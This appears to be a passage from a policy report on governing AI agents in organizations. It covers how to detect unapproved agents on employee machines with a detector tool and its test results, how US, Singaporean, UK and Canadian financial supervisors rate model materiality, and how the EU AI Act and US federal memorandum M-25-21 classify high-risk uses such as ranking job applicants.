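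**Programs on employees' machines** are the most direct evidence of locally run agents. Many companies already keep a list of installed software, and Ullrich points to a free script that searches a computer for OpenClaw's files. Such searches work wherever the laptop is, but only if the company knows what to look for. A home-made agent may be a text file that runs in Python, a common programming language, so the software list shows only Python. Canale and Soulis report that Microsoft's security software can now recognize certain named agents while they run, but a newly written home-made agent would not be one of them.

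**Platform logs** cover agents that staff build on an approved platform. The platform has to store these agents to run them, so an administrator can usually export a list and compare it with the register. This is the most complete method for agents on that platform. Administrators can also check which AI features are switched on in purchased software, and some of the 27 Australian organizations disabled agent features this way. Administrators have to repeat the check after each update.

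**Staff declarations** are the only source that explains what a tool is for. On a short form, staff can report which tool they use, for what task, with what data, and whether it can act without approval. Declarations could reveal any kind of shadow AI, including a script on a personal laptop, but only if people are willing to answer, and most AI users in the KPMG survey had hidden their use at least once. The Australian staff who built their own search tools came forward when they wanted to share the tools, which suggests that people declare more readily when they gain something from it.

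A company that has never searched should probably start with platform lists and login grants. Both already exist, are easy to check, and show what an agent or app can do. Searching employees' machines takes more work, but it is the best way to find the agents that act with an employee's full permissions.

### A detector for employees' machines

Canale and Soulis built a free program called Agent Detector that looks for agents on Windows computers. They began by sorting what employees might run into nine classes:

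| Class | Examples | Does it leave an installation record? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents run by typed commands | Claude Code, OpenAI Codex CLI | Sometimes |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop, the ChatGPT app | Usually |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf | Usually |
| AI added to other code editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Usually |
| Programs that run AI models locally | Ollama, LM Studio | Usually |
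| Browsers and browser extensions with agents | Perplexity Comet | Usually |
| Software kits for building agents | CrewAI, AutoGen | Usually |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model repeatedly and runs commands | No |
| Supporting software | MCP servers | Sometimes |

The detector looks for six kinds of trace: the program's identity, what it does while running, its network connections, installation records, settings and past use. It compares them with a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services. A commercial coding agent on the test computer left all six, but a home-made agent left only two, its connection to an AI provider and the commands it ran.

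Agent Detector reports a home-made agent when it detects a program both contacting a known AI service and running commands. It requires both because a simple chat program also contacts an AI service, and much ordinary software connects to the internet and runs commands. Canale and Soulis illustrate the second problem with "behavioural twins", pairs of programs that do exactly the same things except that only one contacts an AI service. A detector that relies only on behaviour has to flag both or neither.

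To test Agent Detector, Canale and Soulis wrote 12 artificial agents and ran them on one laptop, along with nine harmless programs that included three behavioural twins of the agents and five common programming tasks. They repeated everything five times and compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. They counted a method's detection or false alarm only if it occurred in most of the runs.

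| Method | Agents found, out of 12 | False alarms, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Look for known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Look for suspicious behaviour in programs that run scripts | 9 | 4 |
| Look for suspicious behaviour in any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The first method could not have worked because none of the artificial agents used a known product's name. The two behavioural methods flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. In a company with many programmers, false alarms like these could occur throughout the day.

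Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it would work in a company. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. In a second set of tests, with administrator rights, it found 11. Canale and Soulis had corrected the detector before the final test because earlier versions missed four of the agents and wrongly flagged one of the harmless programs. The final results on those five cases show that the corrections worked, but not how the detector would handle new cases. Nine harmless programs are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the true rate were one in four, nine independent tests would have about a 7% chance of producing none.

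Timing is a bigger problem because the detector normally scans once an hour, while in the main test it scanned each agent within seconds of its start. Some AI providers share internet addresses with unrelated websites. The detector can recognize a connection to these providers only while the computer still stores a record of looking up the provider's name, which was five minutes at most in the tests. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open for an hour.

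Other providers, such as Anthropic, have their own addresses, which makes detection easier. Canale and Soulis tested a detector on an agent that contacted Anthropic every ten seconds and closed the connection in between. The detector found the agent in 15 of 40 scans run at random moments, or 38%. If each hourly scan had the same independent chance, an agent that worked for eight hours would have about a 98% chance of being caught at least once, compared with 38% for one that worked for a single hour. Hourly scans are therefore much better at finding agents that people use every day than agents that someone runs once.

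The detector missed all three agents in a separate set of harder cases, including one that ran for only five seconds. A determined employee can hide an agent from this kind of software, so a company also needs controls on what its accounts can do.

Searching employees' machines is also surveillance. Agent Detector doesn't read prompts or files, but its hourly results gradually show when each person works with an agent. In France, companies with at least 50 employees must inform and consult their works council, which represents staff, before introducing tools that can monitor employees' activity. Canale and Soulis suggest a trial in which the detector shows users no notices, so the company can measure false alarms before it interrupts anyone. The company would still have to tell staff about the trial.

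### Blocking, amnesty and approved alternatives

Blocking shadow AI after finding it may backfire. In the KPMG survey, misuse such as uploading company information to public AI tools was most common among employees whose employer had banned generative AI, at 67%, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy.

But these figures do not show that bans cause misuse. Some employers may have introduced a ban because staff were already uploading confidential files. Employees without a policy also have fewer rules to break. Only about 6% of employees reported a ban, so the 67% comes from a small group. The survey does show that many people ignore bans, which is a good reason not to rely on a ban alone.

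Blocking can also hide the problem. Several of the Australian managers feared that staff would move to personal phones and laptops, where the company couldn't see what they used. Even the organization that reported no shadow AI after early blocking may have had some on personal devices. Most of the 27 preferred to monitor staff use and talk to staff about it.

These arguments apply more to chatbots than to agents. An employee can retype a question on a phone, but an agent on a personal phone can't release the company's payments unless it has access to the company's systems. Blocking that access is therefore more effective than blocking a website. All 27 organizations blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek after government advice, and Bitdefender recommends keeping OpenClaw off company devices. Narrow bans like these are easier to explain and enforce than a ban on all unapproved AI.

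Most organizations in the study also offered an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot. Managers believed this reduced the risk, but shadow use continued. Some staff had formed habits before the official tool arrived, and others couldn't get access to it or found that it lacked features they wanted. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues did not measure use before and after, so it is unclear how much the approved tools helped. An approved tool is more likely to work if it does the same job as the unapproved one. One manager told staff who preferred a public chatbot that they could choose some of the same models within Copilot.

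Slow approval gives people another reason to go around the rules. Some of the organizations planned their spending four or five years ahead, while an employee could open a chatbot account almost immediately. A company could approve agents within a day or two if they read only non-confidential data and cannot change anything. Reviewers would then have more time for agents that can send messages, edit records or spend money.

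A company could encourage people to declare the AI tools they already use by offering an amnesty, a period of perhaps a month in which nobody faces discipline for declaring an unapproved tool. There is little direct evidence on how well this works, but it addresses an obstacle to finding these tools, since many employees hide their use of AI. It would probably work best if the company announced that it would start searching machines afterwards, and if people who declared a useful tool had a good chance of keeping it. The main risk is that staff treat the amnesty as approval, so the company should make clear that declared agents still need a review.

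Agent Detector takes a milder approach. It shows the user a notice listing the unapproved tools it has found, with a link to the company's policy and a request to acknowledge it. This suits the many employees who do not know the rules. But the notice returns at every scan while the tool remains, and people who see the same message every hour may stop reading it. The notice also does not stop a dangerous agent from running.

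The response should therefore depend on what the AI can do. If the clerk in the accounts department declares an agent that can release payments, the company should cut off the agent's access to the bank the same day, even during an amnesty. It can then ask what the clerk needed. If the registered invoice agent does the job, the clerk can switch to it. Otherwise, the company should register and rate the clerk's agent before anyone uses it again. A colleague who declares a tool that only summarizes public tax guidance could keep using it while someone fills in the form.

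## How financial supervisors define materiality

After an organization registers an agent, it has to decide how much the agent matters. Financial supervisors usually begin with materiality, but they differ on what counts toward it. US banks look at the size and importance of the decisions a model supports. Singapore's central bank, MAS, also wants firms to consider how far they rely on AI without a person checking it. An agent that handles small sums with little oversight could therefore rank higher under MAS's approach than under the US one.

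In the US, Singapore, the UK and Canada, each firm rates its own systems. The supervisor sets out the factors to consider and may later question the rating.

### The United States: exposure and purpose

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance on models (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into numerical estimates. This definition includes credit scores but excludes spreadsheets that only add up invoices and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories.

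A model's materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how significant the model's output is to the bank's decisions, and a bank can often measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio the model covers. Purpose is a matter of judgement. The agencies generally regard a model as riskier if the bank uses it to meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. Either factor alone can make a model material, so a model that covers a small portfolio may still need close oversight if a regulator relies on the results.

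The bank assesses inherent risk separately from materiality, based on the model's complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and any limits in the data. Suppose a bank uses a complicated neural network to choose which customers receive a leaflet, and a simple formula to estimate losses on $20 billion of mortgages. The network has the higher inherent risk, but the formula is far more material and would normally get more oversight.

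Separating inherent risk from materiality also helps a bank choose a remedy. Developers can lower inherent risk by simplifying the model or finding better data, but those changes don't lower materiality, which depends on what the bank uses the model for.

If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may need only to identify the model and monitor both its performance and the conditions under which it could become material. The monitoring is easy to neglect. A bank that rates the leaflet model as immaterial should write down what would change that rating, such as using the same scores to set interest rates.

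For other models, the bank bases its testing, validation and monitoring on inherent risk and materiality together. The new guidance drops the yearly minimum for reviews. A bank normally validates a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need may use the model before validation if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely.

The agencies want banks to consider aggregate risk as well as rate each model, because models that depend on one another or share data, assumptions or methods can fail together. It would be useful to assess agents this way too. A bank might reasonably call an agent immaterial if it handles $5 million of payments a year. But if 40 such agents run on the same base model, one faulty update could affect agents that together handle $200 million a year.

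The agencies do not specify who in the bank should assign the rating, but they expect "effective challenge", a critical review of the model by experts with enough independence and influence to force a change. They care more about how rigorous this review is than about which department does it.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or has moved beyond ordinary community banking. It is not enforceable, and the agencies state that they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

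### The exclusion of agents

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they consider these models "novel and rapidly evolving". They add in the same footnote that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool or system the guidance does not cover. A bank therefore still has to decide how dangerous its agents are, but the footnote lists no factors for doing so.

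The boundary is awkward when an agent uses a conventional model. Suppose a bank gives its invoice agent a statistical model that scores each invoice for signs of fraud. The guidance covers the fraud model, which the bank would normally validate if it is material, but not the agent that reads the score and decides what to do next. The fraud model could pass every test while the agent misreads its scores or fails to request them, so it would be sensible for the bank to test the two together.

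The footnote also does not define generative or agentic AI, so two banks could classify the same system differently. A team that wanted to avoid its bank's model validators might have a reason to call its system an agent. The bank can remove that reason by reviewing agents at least as strictly as it reviews models.

When the agencies published the revision, they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including agents, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). A request for information only collects views and evidence. The agencies would still have to decide whether to write guidance for agents, draft it and probably consult on it, so banks should not wait for an official US rating method.

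The exclusion can be read as a prudent delay. The guidance covers methods that produce numerical estimates, and much of it would fit agents badly. For example, validators can compare a model's predicted losses with the losses that later occurred, but an agent's output may be a series of actions with no single correct answer. If the agencies had stretched the old tests to cover agents, banks might have spent years producing documents without learning much about the real dangers. Guidance on agents written in 2026 could also have become outdated quickly. Because the guidance isn't enforceable, leaving agents out removed no binding protection.

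The other reading is that the exclusion leaves a gap just as banks are adopting agents. *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that financial firms already use them for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. The watchdog is the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body whose members include authorities from all four countries. In June 2026 it called for tighter controls and warned that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed". On this view, the systems that most need a common rating method lack one. Banks that had been applying the 2011 guidance to their agents also lost it as a reference, though they can still choose to apply it.

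The agencies had good reasons to keep agents out of this document, but weaker reasons for giving banks no factors. A supervisor can name a few broad factors without fixing the technical details, as Singapore has done. How much the gap matters will depend largely on how long it lasts and whether large banks develop their own methods in the meantime.

### Singapore: impact, complexity and reliance

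MAS chose a much wider scope. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the final MAS guidelines of the same name, issued on 7 October 2026, apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including AI agents. A small insurer with one chatbot therefore falls under the same guidelines as a large bank with hundreds of agents, although MAS expects much less of the insurer.

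In November 2025, MAS published a draft for consultation that proposed firms assess materiality using three factors: impact, complexity and reliance (Waystone, *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, 2026). In its 2024 review, MAS had found banks already using the same three groups of factors to rate their AI.

In Singapore, impact covers financial, operational, regulatory and reputational harm to the firm, its customers and other stakeholders. This is broader than the US approach, which defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences. If a bank's agent wrongly refused to pay a supplier, the supplier's loss would count towards impact in Singapore, but under the US definition it would matter mainly if it cost the bank money.

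Complexity concerns the AI itself and how new its use is. A language model that reads documents in many formats is more complex than a formula with six inputs. A familiar technique can also become riskier when a firm applies it to a new task.

Reliance depends on how much autonomy the AI has and how closely people are involved. It is the most useful of the three for agents, whose autonomy can change while their tools stay the same.

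The drawback of reliance is that it includes the effect of a control in the rating. An agent scores lower if a person reviews its work, even if that person has stopped paying attention, so the agent may get less testing because of a safeguard that no longer works. A firm can guard against this by rating the agent both with and without the human review. If the two ratings are far apart, the lower one depends heavily on the review, and the firm should test the reviewers as well as the agent.

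The final MAS Guidelines cover the same four areas as the draft. *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (Mondo Visione, 2025), MAS's announcement of the draft, lists them as oversight, risk management systems, controls over the AI life cycle, and the capabilities that firms need. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the final version also makes firms accountable for managing the risks of third-party AI. A firm that built its rating method around the draft should still check its factors against the final wording.

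The clearest change is the timetable. MAS had proposed a single 12-month transition period, according to Linklaters. Under the final version, firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems by 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capabilities by 7 October 2028.

This order makes sense because rating has to come before controls. But a firm could rate an agent as highly material in late 2027 and still have almost a year before MAS expects the full set of controls. The firm should not wait that long if the agent can move money.

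Tan reported that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful for agentic AI. MAS is also working with financial firms on safeguards for agents through BuildFin.ai, its programme for the responsible development and use of AI in finance (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*). Until any more specific guidance arrives, Singaporean firms have to manage the risks of their agents under general principles. US banks may also get specific advice later, but for now they have no principles written to cover agents.

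A firm that departs from MAS guidelines commits no offence, but MAS can consider the firm's compliance when it assesses how risky the firm is. That gives a Singaporean bank a stronger incentive to follow them than a US bank has to follow SR 26-2.

### The United Kingdom and Canada: materiality with complexity

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, set out its approach in *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023). It took effect on 17 May 2024 and applies to the mostly larger banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own internal models.

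Under SS1/23, a bank assigns each model to a tier based on the model's materiality and complexity. Materiality includes measures of size, such as the value of the assets or the number of customers the model affects. It also includes the model's importance to business decisions and its possible effect on the bank's solvency and financial performance. Complexity covers the data, the method, how the bank has implemented the model and how widely staff use it. For newer technologies, the bank may also consider whether the model uses unstructured data such as free text, how well people can explain its results, and whether it might be biased.

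The UK and US factors are similar, since what the PRA calls complexity is close to what the US agencies call inherent risk. The main difference is that a US bank may classify a model as immaterial based only on its exposure and purpose, whereas in the UK complexity contributes to the tier from the start. A complex model with modest financial effects is therefore less likely to be overlooked in the UK.

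The tier then determines how intensively the bank validates, monitors and controls the model. The PRA expects someone who is well informed and objective to review the tiers periodically, because the facts behind them can change. It also expects the bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

SS1/23 has no separate rating for agents. But the PRA defines a model more broadly than the US agencies do, including qualitative outputs as well as numerical ones. An agent that reads an invoice and labels it "matched" fits this definition much better than the US one, even without the footnote. A UK bank would find it hard to argue that an important agent is entirely outside SS1/23, although parts of the agent, such as the software that makes a payment, may not count as a model.

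Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published the final version of *Guideline E-23* in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers all the financial institutions that OSFI regulates, including insurers, while the 2017 version covered only deposit-taking institutions. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods.

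An institution gives each model a risk rating based on quantitative and qualitative factors. The quantitative factors include the size and growth of the portfolio the model covers and the possible operational, security or financial effects. The qualitative factors include the model's purpose, its complexity, its level of autonomy, the reliability of its input data and its effects on customers. The rating determines how much scrutiny the model receives throughout its life.

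Two of these factors, autonomy and the reliability of input data, are particularly relevant to agents. Autonomy plays much the same part as reliance does in Singapore. Input reliability matters because forged documents and prompt injection can mislead an agent. A Canadian bank would therefore have good reason to give a higher risk rating to an agent that reads outside email than to the same agent reading only the bank's own records.

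### Objections about the burden

A broad scope adds work, because a firm must look at a system before it can decide that the system is unimportant. If a firm has 600 uses of AI and each rating takes three hours, the ratings take 1,800 hours, or about a year's work for one person, before proportionate controls save any effort. The firm can reduce this work by starting with a few screening questions, such as whether the AI can change records or affect customers, and saving the full assessment for the systems that need it.

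The industry could raise such concerns in MAS's consultation. The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026) wrote to MAS on 30 January 2026, the day before the consultation closed, and welcomed the opportunity to comment. MAS later reported "strong support" among respondents for a principles-based approach proportionate to risk. This is MAS's own summary, and firms that support proportionality in general may still object to particular requirements.

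MAS responded by keeping the wide scope and giving firms flexibility within it. Each firm can decide how to meet the expectations, given the nature and scale of its AI use. The second phase also has a later deadline than the draft proposed. MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, said the principles-based approach would help firms manage risk proportionately as AI develops, according to Fintech News Singapore. The disadvantage is that firms must interpret the principles themselves, so two banks could use the same three factors and still put similar agents in different tiers.

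US regulators went further in reducing the burden on banks, with the $30 billion threshold, the light treatment of immaterial models and the promise not to criticize departures from the guidance. The Federal Reserve attributes the revision partly to 15 years of industry feedback. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its earlier guidance did not require them to validate their models every year, probably because some banks or examiners believed it did.

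The PRA also narrowed the scope of its 2022 proposal, which would have applied to UK banks generally. The final version covers only banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements. This spares smaller banks much work, but it is a poor way to decide who needs to rate agents, because a small bank with no internal capital models can still buy a powerful agent.

### The four regimes compared

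| | United States | Singapore | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Guidelines on AI Risk Management | SS1/23 | Guideline E-23 |
| Date of effect | Issued 17 April 2026 | 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 | 17 May 2024 | 1 May 2027 |
| Firms covered | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | All financial institutions | Banks with permission to use internal models for capital | All financial institutions that OSFI regulates |
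| What the firm rates | Quantitative models | AI of all kinds | Models, including those with qualitative outputs | Models, including AI and machine learning |
| Main factors | Exposure and purpose for materiality; inherent risk separately | Impact, complexity and reliance (2025 draft) | Materiality and complexity | Size, effects, purpose, complexity, autonomy and data reliability, among others |
| Who rates | The bank, with challenge from independent experts | The firm, under the oversight of its board and senior managers | The bank, with periodic objective review of the tiers | The institution |
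| What the rating decides | How rigorous oversight is; immaterial models may need only identification and monitoring | How extensive the controls are | How intensively the bank validates, monitors and controls the model | How much scrutiny the model gets throughout its life |
| Agents | Excluded, but the bank's own governance should cover them | Included; consultation on further guidance in 2027 | No separate category; the broad definition of a model can include them | No separate category; the definition includes AI, and autonomy is a factor |

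Suppose a large bank uses the invoice-payment agent to pay its own suppliers. The agent pays 60,000 invoices a year, worth $300 million in total, and a clerk approves each payment.

The US guidance excludes the agent, but the bank could borrow its factors. The exposure is small compared with a large bank's loan portfolio. The purpose is mostly routine, since paying suppliers doesn't satisfy a regulator or manage the bank's financial risks. A cautious bank might rate the purpose a little higher, because the agent drafts entries that feed the monthly accounts and the agencies mention errors in financial statements among the harms models can cause. The agent's inherent risk would be high, because it is complex and reads documents that may be forged, but inherent risk is not part of materiality, so the bank could still reasonably conclude that the agent is immaterial. It might then do little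 more than list the agent and monitor it.

Under Singapore's three factors, the impact would be moderate because the bank could lose money to fraud and suppliers could go unpaid. Complexity would be high because the agent combines a language model with eight tools. Reliance would be fairly low as long as the clerk really checks the payments. The middle tier seems about right, but the top tier would be more suitable if the clerk approves almost everything without reading it.

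A UK bank would probably rate the agent low on materiality and high on complexity. Payments of $300 million a year are unlikely to threaten a large bank's solvency, but the agent reads unstructured documents and its choices may be hard to explain. A Canadian bank would reach a similar view on size and complexity, and would also consider the agent's limited autonomy and the unreliability of invoices from outsiders. Both banks could justify putting the agent in the middle tier.

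An agent's tier depends heavily on how the bank combines its factors, and none of the four supervisors gives a single formula for this. Suppose the UK bank scores an agent 1 out of 3 for materiality and 3 out of 3 for complexity. Averaging the scores gives a 2, which puts the agent in the middle tier. Using the higher score puts it in the top tier, and letting low materiality override everything else puts it in the bottom tier. The bank should choose its rule before it rates any agents, and test the rule on a few familiar cases to see whether the results are sensible.

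Reversibility is also missing from the main factors. A bank can consider it under impact or materiality, but a rater could assess both without asking whether the money can be recovered. A rater who looks mainly at the total value of the invoices could miss how much depends on the agent's one irreversible tool.

Now suppose the bank lets the agent pay invoices under $1,000 without the clerk's approval. These make up 70% of the invoices but only 5% of the value, so the agent makes 42,000 unapproved payments a year, worth $15 million in total. The change hardly affects the agent's materiality under the US factors, because the agent has the same purpose and still handles $300 million. It may not affect materiality under the UK factors either, unless the bank treats autonomy as part of complexity. The agent's reliance score would rise in Singapore, as would its autonomy score in Canada. A fraudster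 who learned of the limit could send 500 forged invoices for $900 each and take $450,000 without a clerk seeing any of them.

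## Risk classes set by law

Financial supervisors leave each firm to rate its own systems. Some laws and government rules instead name specific uses of AI and attach duties to them, regardless of the firm's rating. The European Union's AI Act does this for companies and public bodies, and a White House memorandum does it for US federal agencies. Under both, an agent's class can change when someone gives it a new task.

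### How the EU AI Act sorts uses

The Act divides most duties between two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or starts using it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A company that builds an agent for its own staff is usually both.

To classify a use, an organization should first check whether the Act bans it. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. An agent that judged employees' moods from their faces on video calls would normally be illegal unless it did so for medical or safety reasons.

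A legal use may still be classed as high-risk, in one of two ways. The first applies to AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if product law requires a third-party assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, clarified that AI meant only to assist users or improve performance is not a safety component. Few office agents will be classed as high-risk this way.

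The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It includes credit scoring of individuals, for example, but not most other banking work. The list is exhaustive, and the Commission can change it only through a formal legal procedure, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Having a person review the output does not take a use off the list.

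### Exceptions and profiling

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system from the high-risk class if the system does one of four limited jobs:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
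- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefit claim. Recommending whether to grant the claim would go too far.

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, health or performance at work. The Commission gives the example of a system that looks for unusual hiring decisions. It could qualify for the third exception, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

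The provider decides whether an exception applies. It must document its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database, where customers can check the claim. Authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

### Transparency and everything else

Article 50 adds transparency duties that can apply whether or not a system is high-risk. If a system deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that answers customers by itself would normally need a notice that it is AI. If an employee reviews and sends the agent's drafts, the customer is dealing with the employee, so this duty probably does not apply. Deployers must also disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

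These classes add no special duties for other uses. The organization must still take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, and laws on data protection and discrimination continue to apply.

### The dates now in force

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the amending regulation that postponed them entered into force on 27 July. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

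| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

These dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then, standards bodies had published only one of the official standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

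A system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption is unreliable for agents, because their designs change often.

### What a deployer must do

Article 26 of the Act requires an organization that uses a high-risk system to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
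- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if it may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and report serious incidents;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them;
- inform workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace;
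- tell people when an Annex III system makes decisions about them or helps to make them;
- cooperate with the authorities.

Public authorities must also register their use of most Annex III systems. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private firms, including those that score individuals' credit, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

Most of these duties depend on the deployer knowing that it has a high-risk system. A company cannot warn applicants that an agent ranks them, or keep the agent's logs, if only one manager knows about the ranking.

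### An office agent that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company buys a general office agent that reads documents and drafts emails. A manager with 300 job applications asks it to rank them and name the best ten. Annex III lists evaluating job applicants but not drafting ordinary business emails, so the agent is now being put to a listed use, even though its base model, instructions, tools and permissions have not changed.

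Even if the manager reads the ten applications carefully and chooses someone else, the use would still be high-risk because the ranking influences who gets an interview. The agent also uses personal data to judge how suitable each person is, which would normally count as profiling, so no exception would be available.

Other tasks around hiring fall into different classes. This table applies the Commission's draft to the same agent, assuming that it performs each task separately:

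| Task | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply to a customer | Not high-risk | Not a listed use |
| Email applicants to confirm receipt | Exempt | Does not affect anyone's chances |
| Schedule interviews | Exempt | Purely logistical |
| Check a lawyer's bar membership | Exempt | Only confirms a fact |
| Copy CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | Organizes facts without judging them |
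| Rank the applicants | High-risk | Evaluates people and influences selection |
| Answer a new employee's questions about company policy | Not high-risk | The hiring is over |

The manager's request may also change the company's legal role. If the supplier clearly limited the agent to other work, a company that changes the agent's intended purpose to ranking applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have a provider's much heavier duties, such as technical documentation and a conformity assessment. It is unclear whether a single request changes the intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes between companies.

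A register that lists only systems would miss this. So would software that checks for changes to an agent's model, tools and standing instructions, because the manager typed the request into an ordinary conversation. The agent's entry should therefore link to a list of its uses. For each use, the company should record the department, the people affected, the legal class, any exception claimed and whether the company is the provider or the deployer. The entry's scope should also exclude hiring until someone approves it.

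If the company does want AI to rank applicants, it could set up a separate hiring agent and forbid the general office agent from ranking them. The people overseeing the hiring agent would then have only one use to monitor, and the company could keep that agent's logs without also keeping logs of every email the office agent drafts.

### What the Commission's guidance says about agents

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

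The Commission proposes assessing linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, rather than creating a separate class for agents. Suppose a company uses three agents in hiring. One extracts facts from CVs, another checks professional licences, and the third uses their results to rank the applicants. The first two might each be exempt on their own, but here all three would form a single high-risk system. A company therefore couldn't avoid the rules by dividing a decision into small steps. A separable function that does not feed the decision, such as sending acknowledgement emails, could keep its exemption.

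The draft is less clear about how far this rule extends. Read literally, one passage would deny the exceptions to any AI that is part of a complex interconnected system, such as an agentic one. Another applies the rule only to linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose. The narrower reading makes more sense, because under the broader one, AI that only schedules interviews could lose its exception just for being part of an agentic system.

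The Commission looks at how the provider presents a general-purpose system. If the provider markets an agent for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended and the system as high-risk. A ban on hiring decisions in the terms of service would not change this classification if the provider's advertisements showed the agent sorting CVs.

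This prevents a provider from selling an agent for every task without accepting responsibility for any of them. But it could make a general office agent high-risk even in a company that uses it only to draft emails. Providers will probably respond by excluding hiring, credit scoring and similar uses throughout their documents. More of the responsibility would then fall on customers who ignore the exclusions.

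### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It does not regulate private companies' own use of AI. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, access to jobs or credit, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or strategic government assets.

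The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. These include screening applicants for federal jobs, so an AI agent that ranked applicants for a federal office would normally be in this class. An official who disagrees must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. As in the EU, AI can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

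The EU list is closed, but a US agency must also apply the general definition to uses that are not on its list. The US definition is narrower in one respect, because the AI's output must be a principal basis for the decision. A US agency could therefore argue that a ranking was only one of several things its recruiters considered. That argument would be weak in the EU if the ranking had influenced the result.

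Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

1. Test it before deployment. An agency without access to the underlying model can send the service test questions and observe the answers.
2. Complete an impact assessment, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI and a signature from the person who accepts the risk.
3. Monitor its performance and any harmful effects.
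4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Collect feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices. They must safely stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific system if following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

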